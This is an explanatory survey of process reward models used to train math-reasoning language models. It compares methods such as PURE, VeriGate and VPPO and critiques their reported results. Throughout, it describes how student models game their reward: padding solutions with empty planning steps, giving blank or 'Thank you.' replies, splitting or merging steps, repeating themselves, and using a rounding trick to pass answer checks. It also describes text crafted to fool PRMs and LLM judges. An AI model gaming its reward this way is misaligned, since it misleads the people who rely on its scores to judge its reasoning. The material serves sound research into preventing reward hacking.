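Many versions shrink the later scores by a discount factor, which PURE's analysis sets to 1. In the minimum form, let w be the step with the lowest score. Then

- Gₜ = r_w for every step up to and including w
- Gₜ = 0 for every step after w

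Suppose a student model attempts Maya's pencil problem in four steps: twelve pencils make four sets (+1), each set costs $2 (+1), four sets cost $6 (−1), and the change is therefore $4 (+0.5). The scores sum to 1.5, and the minimum is −1. Now suppose the student adds two empty planning steps at the start, and the PRM gives each +1.

| Step | Score | Summed return | Minimum-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
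| "Let us read the problem carefully" | +1 | 3.5 | −1 |
| "We will work step by step" | +1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Twelve pencils make four sets | +1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Each set costs $2 | +1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Four sets cost $6 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| The change is $4 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The padding raises the sum from 1.5 to 3.5 and leaves the minimum at −1. When rewards are summed, the empty steps also have the highest returns in a solution that gets the answer wrong. Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real training example, where the three planning steps had summed returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and all six solution steps had negative returns. Training on such examples teaches the student to write plans instead of solving the problem.

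By using the minimum form, PURE gives up much of the detail that makes step scores attractive. The two correct steps before the error get the same −1 as the error itself, roughly as they would from an answer check, and the step after the error gets no signal.

In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores and then adding them up as usual:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

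A lower temperature T gives more weight to the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value PURE uses, both versions of the pencil solution total −1.00. At T = 1, the four-step version would total −0.41 and the padded one −0.20, so padding would still raise the total slightly. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. However, the scores for T = 0.1 exactly match those of a differently labelled run in their main results, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

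Scoring a solution by its lowest step reward removes the incentive to pad, because adding a step can never raise the minimum. But leaving out a step can raise it, which creates an incentive to write as little as possible. If the student wrote only the two planning steps, its minimum would be +1, compared with −1 if it attempted the problem and made a mistake.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the same principle to training the PRM itself, which learns from final answers to credit or blame the steps that decided the outcome.

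### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It was a good PRM for its time. Using it to choose among 1,024 answers from another model raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4% to 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer. It also had the highest average score of the PRMs they compared on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution.

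They then trained three Qwen2.5 base models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight solutions per problem. The reward was an answer check, the step scores alone, or the step scores plus an answer check on a random 10% of the problems.

With summed step scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, whether or not training also used the answers for 10% of the problems. By step 80 its average over five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum form and step scores alone, training went well until about step 270. Then the PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The same thing happened in all of PURE's runs that relied on step scores alone. Adding the answers for 10% of the problems kept training stable, even at twice the learning rate.

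Step scores also sped up learning. Both minimum-form runs reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as the answer-check run in about 30% as many training steps. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to run the PRM and the work of collecting the human labels used to train it.

The paper's headline result is an average of 53.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with step scores and some answers. Each table cell gives the average over all five tests, with the average excluding AMC23, a competition test, in brackets.

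| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5 (37.5) | 38.6 (35.2) | 33.5 (31.9) |
| Answer check | 48.3 (45.3) | 43.8 (41.0) | 40.6 (37.0) |
| Step scores | 48.3 (45.4) | 45.6 (42.0) | 40.3 (37.9) |
| Step scores and 10% of answers | 53.3 (46.0) | 47.6 (44.5) | 43.3 (40.4) |

The combined reward's five-point lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60%. AMC23 has 40 questions, and each model answered each question once, so the gap is nine questions. Without AMC23, the three rewards are within a point of one another. The paper gives the average for step scores alone as 49.3%, slightly ahead of the answer check, but the five printed scores average 48.3%, level with the answer check.

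Results on the other two base models support combining the rewards more strongly. With AMC23 excluded, the combination scores about 3.5 points higher than the answer check alone on each model. It also leads on every individual test except AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B and AMC23 with the smallest model, where the two tie. These results still come from single runs. Cheng and colleagues also report the best version saved during each run, so the scores for step rewards alone leave out the damage from hacking, and a developer without reference answers would not know when to stop training to avoid that damage.

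*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) tested PURE more rigorously by running its code three times per setting with two new PRMs. Both PRMs started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the solutions in PRM800K. One learned from the human labels, while the other learned instead from a language model's judgements of many solutions considered together.

With the human-label PRM, all three students hacked the reward, even when training included the answers to 10% of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 training steps when trained on step scores alone. In one run with the smallest student, hacking began earlier with the answers than without them. With the label-free PRM, both Math students completed all 532 training steps on step scores alone with no signs of hacking. Over three tests, they averaged 1.7 and 4.1 points more than the same students trained with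 an answer check. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B still hacked this PRM, at around training step 100.

These results undercut two of Cheng and colleagues' conclusions. A few ground-truth answers do not reliably protect a student from a weak scorer. Nor is hacking inevitable when a student trains on a PRM alone, at least over runs of this length, although both they and DeepSeek had said it was. A PRM's ability to find errors in ordinary solutions is also a poor guide to how well it resists hacking. The label-free PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for Cheng and colleagues' PRM, yet only the label-free one lasted a full run without help from answers.

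### Plans, giant steps and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues sort the hacking they saw into three kinds. One of these, planning without solving, results from summed returns. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one student wrote seven headed steps that explained which identities to use and how to combine the terms. The last step was to "compute the final value", but the student never substituted a number or gave the answer, 12. Each step was sensible advice, so a PRM that judged the steps one at a time had little basis for penalising them.

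The student wrote its whole solution as one step because of a flaw in the *baseline*, the average that training subtracts from each reward. In an early version, Cheng and colleagues took the average reward per step in the other solutions and subtracted it once for every step. Suppose the other solutions each have four steps and total 0.8, so the baseline is 0.2 per step. A new solution that also totals 0.8 gets 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0 if it has four steps, −0.8 if it has eight, and +0.6 if it has one. The PRM treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the student stopped leaving blank lines.

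In one such solution, the student had to find a median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. It chose coordinates that did not fit those lengths and got √545, about 23.3, instead of 30. Because the solution merged every step into one, the PRM had only one chance to detect the error. Cheng and colleagues removed the incentive to merge steps by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum length instead of the number of steps.

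Empty or irrelevant replies were the most common outcome when students trained on step scores alone. The student would write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. This kind of PRM scores each step using only the question and any earlier steps, not what comes afterwards. "Thank you." contains no mathematical mistake, and a good solution could still follow, so a high score is defensible. But because the reply ends there, its only score is also its minimum, and a student whose real attempts usually include a doubtful step gets a higher reward by not attempting the problem.

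Left-to-right reading makes this exploit possible, but the labels affect which exploit a student finds. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, three PRMs read from left to right and had seen the same solutions, but their students behaved differently. The human-label PRM gave nearly blank replies a reward of about 0.65, and its students ended up writing them. With the label-free PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the first sentence of a correct solution and stopped. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly set out the two cases and solved neither, which earned 0.99. The researchers then trained the third PRM by SFT on the label-free PRM's labels. Its student put a complete solution into one long step, which is much less harmful.

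Cheng and colleagues hoped that *generative* judges, which write out their verdict instead of attaching a number to each step, would avoid the problem. A judge that processes the whole reply can at least detect that nothing follows "Thank you." But Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many such judges also accept replies that contain no answer, even when the judges are given the correct one. On a set of general questions, a reply consisting only of a stock opening phrase passed 67% of the time with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge, 29% with GPT-4o and 0.5% with Claude 4. In one training run against the Qwen judge, the student's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

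This weakness was fairly easy to train away. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from ordinary solutions, all marked as wrong, to 160,000 labelled examples. Judges trained on the larger set almost never accepted the empty replies, including phrases that were not in the added data, and they agreed with human markers as well as before. A student might still find another kind of reply that the new judges score incorrectly, but the team did not report training a student against them.

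### Repetitive answers that counted as correct

Training can also fail because of the answers the checker accepts. In another run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the answers for 10% of the problems and doubled the weight of the step scores. Training remained stable for 360 steps, while the student's wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than its correct ones. At step 361, some answers that the checker marked correct were also highly repetitive or hit the length limit. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed.

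The PRM could in principle have penalised the repetition, which the answer check ignores, but its training data contained no examples of it. Cheng and colleagues argue that rewarding a few of these answers was enough to make repetition spread within only five updates to the student.

Withholding the reward from correct answers that scored high on a measure of repetition did not stop training from collapsing. The measure detected only passages that recurred word for word, and the student began repeating itself in near-synonyms.

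This explanation fits the timing, but it rests mainly on one run with an unusual reward. The remedy's failure could also mean that the rewards for repetitive answers were a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. Students in on-policy distillation fell into loops almost as suddenly without any answer check, so repetition can have other causes. A cleaner test would start from the student at step 360 and compare runs with and without the few repetitive answers that were rewarded.

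### What raises a step score

The exploits so far came from students in training. Researchers have also edited finished solutions to see which changes a PRM rewards. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made three kinds of edit that should not affect whether a solution is correct. They added steps that restated earlier ones, reordered independent steps, and inserted words expressing confidence. They used 4,687 solutions and five PRMs. The table shows how often each edit raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

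| PRM | Restatements (%) | Reordering (%) | Confident words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| RLHFlow | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Skywork | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |

Confident wording had a fairly small effect. Length and order mattered more, and which of them mattered most depended on the PRM. RLHFlow's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness before any edit, so the correlation could not fall much, which makes RLHFlow look very robust. Restatements lowered the correlation from 0.43 to about 0.35 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and reordering lowered it from 0.38 to 0.23 for Math-Shepherd.

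Shihab and colleagues scored each solution by the average over its steps, which creates its own incentive to pad. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m restatements with an average score of s changes the result by

m(s − r) / (k + m)

Suppose a model adds two restatements that score 0.9 each. Adding them to four steps that average 0.6 raises the average to 0.7, while adding them to four steps that average 0.3 raises it to 0.5. The weaker solution gains twice as much, so averaging rewards padding more when the reasoning is worse. The sum would rise by 1.8 in both cases, and the minimum would not change.

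Average effects can also hide cases that a student could exploit. Restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's scores slightly on average, by 0.027, but raised them by more than 10% in over a fifth of solutions. RL would reinforce the restatements that raised scores and discourage the rest. However, a 10% rise is tiny if the original score is close to zero. The team also trained no students, so the table shows where a PRM is vulnerable but not how those weaknesses would affect training. Half of the solutions also contained errors that a language model had inserted on purpose, which may be easier or harder to spot than a student's own.

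In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found PRMs less sensitive to wording. They had GPT-4o rephrase solutions, or make them wordier or more concise, and checked that the mathematics stayed the same. Scores from a Skywork PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, both with 7 billion parameters, almost always changed by less than 0.1. The wordier versions scored slightly lower on average. These results are compatible with the effect of restatements in *EST-PRM*, because longer sentences do not add steps, and Tiwari and colleagues did not average over steps.

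Edits that damaged the logic had uneven effects. Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered the average score by 0.85 with the Qwen PRM and 0.45 with the Skywork PRM. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. Removing the question lowered it by only 0.07 and 0.20, so both PRMs were largely scoring the text's internal consistency. The paper is inconsistent on some details. Its text describes the Skywork PRM as better at detecting a solution to the wrong question, but its table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen. In both versions, each PRM misses errors that the other catches.

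Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that PRMs are "fluency detectors" and not verifiers of reasoning is too strong for the Qwen PRM, which reacted strongly to wrong numbers. It is more accurate for the smallest Skywork PRM, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding 100 tokens found by an optimiser to flawed solutions raised that PRM's average score on eight new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen PRM's score fell. The team attributes the Qwen result to taking the minimum over steps, but they also placed the added text before the solution for Qwen and after it for Skywork, so the cause is uncertain.

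The same Qwen PRM that resisted the optimiser failed badly in training. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student on problems from AIME 2024, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the student answered every question with the same sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The student was probably too weak to solve many AIME problems under any reward, so these runs are little evidence of whether a PRM can help a more capable student. But hacking does not require a summed reward, since the student hacked both the Qwen reward, which was the lowest step score, and the Skywork reward, which was the last step's score.

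To separate style from content, the team rephrased the Skywork student's long, elaborate solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The PRM had scored the original model's solutions at 0.246 on average and the trained student's at 0.641. Rephrasing lowered the student's average to 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43% of the total gain. The other 57% remained, but it does not reflect better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

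Rephrasing ordinary solutions had hardly changed the larger Skywork PRM's scores. The difference in size may explain part of this contrast, but training also searches for wording that a particular scorer rates highly, which a fixed set of edits will mostly miss. Training a model on scores from any reader of its reasoning trace, whether a PRM, a language model or a person, may improve how the reasoning looks more than the reasoning itself.

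Tests that search for high-scoring text are therefore more informative than tests on ordinary solutions. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) optimises traces against a fixed PRM and looks for cases where the score rises after a verified change in correctness. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to repair the PRM instead, by training it on matched comparisons that include plausible but wrong steps. It concentrates on wrong steps that score well, because they do more damage than correct steps that score badly. The student learns to repeat a wrong step if the PRM accepts it, whereas rejecting a correct step makes the student search for longer.

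## Step rewards kept subordinate to the answer check

Step scores do most damage when a student can raise them enough to make up for a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues' minimum-form credit prevents a student from doing this by padding its solutions, but leaves other exploits open. Several other methods rank solutions by the answer check and use step scores only where they can't reverse that ranking. This protects accuracy but limits how much step scores can improve the reasoning, because a solution that reaches the right answer by luck also passes the answer check.

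### Step rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a trainer can add without changing the best policy. Let Φ, the *potential*, be any function that gives a number to a partly finished solution, such as a PRM's estimate of how promising it looks. A step that takes the solution from state s to state s′ earns the added reward

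F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. Suppose a solution has three steps. Call the question s₀, the text after each of the first two steps s₁ and s₂, and the finished solution s₃. With γ = 1, the added rewards sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the trainer also sets the potential of every finished solution to zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the question.

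The table applies this to three attempts at Maya's pencil problem, with Φ = 0.5 for the question. The potentials are made up.

| Solution | Potential after each step | Added rewards | Sum | Answer check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets; $8 spent; $2 left | 0.7, 0.9, 0 | +0.2, +0.2, −0.9 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 − 10 = 2; so the change is $2 | 0.1, 0 | −0.4, −0.1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four sets; $6 spent; $4 left | 0.7, 0.2, 0 | +0.2, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

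Every solution loses 0.5, regardless of how many steps it has or how the PRM rates them. Every policy's average reward therefore falls by 0.5, so the best policy stays the best. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this version of the result, with a fixed number of steps and zero potential at the end.

Step rewards that are not potential-based can lead an agent to repeat a loop of actions for reward. Klassen (2016) gives the example of an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles, in a lecture on the theorem titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. With a potential based on distance from the goal, the agent would lose as much reward riding away as it gained riding back.

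The added rewards can still affect how fast a student learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several RL algorithms, they have the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Better initial estimates can save a lot of exploration. But the added rewards would have no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes the −0.5. The potential can matter only if the trainer credits steps separately.

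### The same idea applied to PRMs

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapted two descendants of this method to PRMs. *Generalized Reward Matching* (GRM) subtracts the solution's average step score from each of its step scores. Scores of +1, +1 and −1 become +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33, which sum to zero. Adding ten empty steps scored +1 would still leave the sum at zero, so padding doesn't raise the total.

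The other method, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping* (ADOPS), changes the step scores only where they would alter the ranking. It lowers them for a wrong solution that would otherwise match or beat the best correct one, and raises them for correct solutions that fall short of the best.

Forbes and colleagues tested both on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Each line of reasoning had a label of +1 or −1, and they added these labels to the answer reward to see which solutions to each question had the highest total. They also tested Delta, the fix for padding that Gao, Xu and colleagues had developed earlier. The table shows percentages of all solutions.

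| Reward | Correct, top total | Correct, lower total | Wrong, top total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plus step scores | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With the unmodified scores, about 30% of the top-ranked solutions were wrong (3.2 out of 10.6), which would give a student an incentive to hack the reward. GRM and ADOPS removed that incentive. However, Forbes and colleagues only recalculated scores for finished solutions and trained no model. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether a student would learn faster or reason better.

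The 44.8% should be interpreted differently than in the paper, which counts every correct solution ranked below the top as an error. Many of these solutions may have ranked lower only because another correct solution had more good steps. If the scores were accurate, a trainer who cares about reasoning would want some correct solutions to rank above others. GRM and ADOPS instead rank all correct solutions equal first.

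This follows from the guarantee. If step scores can't change which policy is best, they can't make a sound solution preferable to an unsound one with the same answer. They may steer a student towards sound reasoning during training, for instance by making good early steps more probable before it has found a shortcut, but a student that already relies on a successful shortcut would earn no more reward by giving it up. Forbes and colleagues do not discuss this. They describe the verifiable reward as the ultimate goal, and by that standard the lucky pencil solution is optimal.

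### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* uses step scores from a PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong, so that the answer check provides no training signal. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO. If every answer is correct, the student gets no reward signal, as in GRPO.

All-wrong groups are common. A student that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time (0.95⁸). A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student produced no correct answer on 45.6% of MATH problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

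When every answer in a group is wrong, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps in that answer. It then subtracts the average of these sums over every step in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Steps followed by highly rated steps get a positive advantage, so the student can still learn from the group.

This is the summed return that Cheng and colleagues say causes padding. VeriGate's developers prove that adding a constant to every sum, or multiplying every sum by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged, but padding does neither. Suppose one failed attempt at the pencil problem has two steps, "four sets" (scored 0.9) and "four sets cost $6, so the change is $4" (scored 0.1). A second attempt begins with two empty planning steps, scored 0.9 each, and then repeats the same two steps.

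| Step | Sum of scores from here on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Short attempt: "four sets" | 1.0 | −0.16 |
| Short attempt: the error | 0.1 | −1.09 |
| Padded attempt: planning | 2.8 | +1.72 |
| Padded attempt: more planning | 1.9 | +0.78 |
| Padded attempt: "four sets" | 1.0 | −0.16 |
| Padded attempt: the error | 0.1 | −1.09 |

Training would encourage only the empty steps. The gate limits the damage by turning off the PRM once one of the eight answers is correct, but training would still reward padding on problems the student never solves.

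The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using eight answers per problem and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model (PRM). These results are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter student.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO (a corrected GRPO, no PRM) | 26.6 |
| Product of the step scores, no answer check | 10.0 |
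| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the gate. Adding it to the crude product reward raised accuracy by almost 17 percentage points, and VeriGate's finer credit then added about one more. The paper reports improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller student and 12% for the larger. These figures average the relative changes on each test, and the gains in percentage points are 3.0 and 1.6. One of the larger student's biggest relative gains, 50% on AIME 2024, comes from answering one more of the 30 questions correctly.

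The VeriGate paper also tracked the PRM's score and the answer check on 2,969 MATH problems that the small student still failed in every attempt after a pass of GRPO. When the reward was the product of the step scores, it rose rapidly while accuracy stayed almost flat. Responses with high scores and wrong answers tended to be longer, with more steps and more stock phrases. This is overoptimisation, but the flat accuracy isn't evidence that VeriGate works better, because accuracy was close to zero under every method. In the final comparison, it was 1.7% with the product reward and 1.6% with VeriGate.

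Training on hard problems was still useful even when students gamed the PRM. Students trained only on those 2,969 problems averaged 23.4% over the six benchmarks with the product reward and 24.7% with VeriGate, compared with 14.9% for GRPO, which provided almost no signal on these problems.

The evidence about reasoning quality comes from a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which was not used in this training. Math-Shepherd gave the product-trained student's answers an average score of 0.03 and those of VeriGate's student 0.14, while the Qwen PRM gave them 0.51 and 0.20. This suggests that the product-trained student had learned the Qwen PRM's weaknesses. The Math-Shepherd scores are weak evidence that VeriGate's student reasoned soundly, because Shihab and colleagues could raise Math-Shepherd's scores by reordering steps. Nobody checked the correct answers for false positives.

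### Credit up to the first error

Wrong solutions often begin with correct steps, which an answer check penalises along with the mistake. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions from a 4-billion-parameter student and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, those correct steps made up 34% of the solution.

*Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization* (VPPO) uses a PRM only to find the first error in a wrong solution. It gives the text before the error a value of 0.5 and the rest 0, while every token of a correct solution gets 1. It then subtracts the group's average. RLKD also stops giving credit at a particular step, but it does so when the step doesn't match the teacher's plan, even if the step is not an error.

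Suppose four attempts all fail, each with its first error halfway through. Each attempt's average reward is 0.25, so the half before the error gets an advantage of +0.25 and the half after it gets −0.25, whereas GRPO would give both halves zero. If one of the four attempts is correct instead, that attempt gets +0.56, and the failed attempts get +0.06 for their good halves and −0.44 for their bad halves. If three are correct, the good half of the one failed attempt gets −0.31. For the stronger, instruction-tuned student, Liu and colleagues replace negative advantages like this one with zero.

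Finding the first error is easier than scoring every step because it has a definite answer. Human markers can identify step 4 as the first error, but they have no definite way to decide whether step 3 deserves 0.7 or 0.8. Steps after the error are even harder to score, since a step such as "$10 − $6 = $4" can be correct arithmetic based on a false premise. Using only the error's location also reduces the incentive to raise PRM scores, because once a step is above the threshold, raising its score from 0.85 to 0.99 does not increase the reward.

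Even this easier task is far from solved. Liu and colleagues treated the first step scoring below 0.8 as the error, and tested the rule on 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench. It marked the right step in 63.2% of them, an earlier step in 25.0%, a later step in 7.3%, and no step in the remaining 4.5%. They consider only the late marks harmful, because those reward a wrong step. Early marks also do some harm, because VPPO then penalises correct steps.

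The students also learned to exploit VPPO's reliance on labels such as "Step 1" to divide a solution. A student could split a long step containing an error into many short ones, putting most of its text before the error, and the number of steps rose sharply. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding credit from the last part of the text before the error, over a stretch as long as the question. This greatly reduced the splitting, though they acknowledge that the cut-off is practical rather than principled.

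Liu and colleagues compared VPPO with GRPO and two other uses of step scores. In "Mixed", the reward is a weighted average of the mean step score (80%) and the answer score (20%). RTS gives a wrong solution a single reward that rises with its share of correct steps. With their settings, that reward is at most about 0.00005, so it matters mainly in groups where every solution is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it there. The figures are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per question.

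| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Mixed | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| RTS | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO scores highest for all three students, while Mixed, which lets step scores outweigh the answer, scores below GRPO for all three. Much of VPPO's lead over GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter student comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where VPPO scored 12.9% and GRPO 5.4%. Without that competition, the lead shrinks from 1.4 points to about 0.5. VPPO also raised pass@128 on two years of AIME by 2.5 to 6.6 points, which suggests that preserving good beginnings keeps more approaches available.

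All these results are based on final answers. VPPO never runs the PRM on a solution with a correct answer, so every token of "12 − 10 = 2" gets full credit. VPPO can make reasoning sounder only by teaching the student to get further towards a correct answer before it makes a mistake.

### Ranking wrong answers against one another

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores in every group. Its method, PROGRS, gives each solution one process score, which it lowers if the step scores fluctuate sharply. It then subtracts the average process score of the group's wrong answers from the score of each wrong answer, while correct answers keep their full score. Finally, PROGRS adds a multiple of the adjusted score to the usual GRPO advantage.

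In one example, a student model had to maximise (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. The argument was fluent enough to get a process score of 0.736. Subtracting the average score of the wrong answers in its group, 0.643, reduced its bonus to 0.093.

The paper argues that subtracting this average reduces noise without changing the expected update. That would be true if the average were subtracted from every answer's reward, but subtracting it only for wrong answers makes them less rewarding, which changes the objective. The change is probably useful.

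With eight answers per problem, PROGRS averaged 35.6% on six benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student. The same training without a PRM averaged 30.7%, and PROGRS without the subtraction averaged 32.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter student, PROGRS led on the three larger tests but scored 57.0% on AMC 2023, where the better baseline scored 66.0%.

Unlike VeriGate and VPPO, PROGRS keeps the process scores of correct answers, so a sound solution can receive a higher reward than a false positive, one that reached the right answer by luck. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured only accuracy and length, so it is unknown whether this made correct solutions sounder.

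### Preferring sound reasoning among correct answers

Giving the answer check complete control has a measurable downside. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, and a program can grade the reasons exactly. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can compute which features of each one determine the decision.

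A reward for the right decision could not distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. It ranked the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. The model almost always got the decision right, so 137 of 150 training steps gave no signal, and the faithfulness of its reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. VeriGate's gate would not have helped, because it stays closed when every answer is correct. Training on the exact grade for reasons raised faithfulness to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

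Arunkumar and colleagues also show the risk of using an imperfect grade instead. One reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the model learned to cite about eight features when three would have been enough. Its reward reached 0.940 while its true faithfulness fell to 0.667, lower than with the decision reward, from which it learned almost nothing.

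A possible compromise is to reward sound steps only when the answer is correct. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses a similar structure. Correct answers get a base reward plus a bonus that is never negative, and wrong answers get no bonus, so a wrong answer can never outrank a correct one. The bonus measures how well an answer's gradient aligns with others, not whether the steps are sound, but a PRM or rubric score could replace it.

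Suppose a correct answer earns 1 plus up to 0.5 for soundness. A sound pencil solution gets 1.5, the lucky one gets 1.1, and two wrong ones get 0. The GRPO advantages are +1.28, +0.68 and −0.98 for each wrong answer, so training still encourages the lucky solution. Once the student nearly always gets the right answer, training discourages lucky solutions. In a group with three sound solutions and one lucky one, the lucky one gets an advantage of −1.73. The bonus therefore works best on problems the student has already learned to answer, where an answer check alone no longer provides a training signal.

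This design gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. An approach that is right 80% of the time and always earns the full bonus averages a reward of 1.2, while one that is always right but earns a bonus of only 0.1 averages 1.1. Training would favour the less accurate approach, even though no wrong answer outranks a correct one. If the bonus comes from a PRM that a student can fool, the student may lose accuracy without reasoning any better. A smaller bonus limits the possible loss of accuracy, but also weakens the preference for sound reasoning.

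The conflict disappears when the answer check covers the reasoning itself. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning therefore cannot pass. For rejected proofs, Kim and Yun scored the steps before the first error separately from everything from the error onwards, much as VPPO does, but with an exact checker in place of a PRM. With 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, but barely changed on ProofNet, going from 19.1% to 19.0%.

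## Limiting how far any part of a solution strays from the teacher

A 300-foot whale has four remoras attached to it, each 45 inches long. A small Qwen model had to calculate their combined length as a percentage of the whale's length. It correctly found that the remoras total 15 feet, but then added this to the whale's length, divided 15 by 315 and got 4.76%. It rounded this to 5, which is the expected answer because 15/300 is exactly 5%.

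The model had been trained by GRPO with an answer check. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step as a rounding trick that the model picked up in training. The paper does not report how often the model used the trick, but an answer check would reward it. If the true answer is P%, the faulty method gives 100P/(100 + P)%, which rounds to P for every whole number up to 7. For 8%, the method gives 7.4%, which rounds to 7.

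To prevent false positives like this one, Zimmer and colleagues kept the answer check as the reward but limited how far the student could stray from its teacher at any point in a solution.

### How an average can hide a bad step

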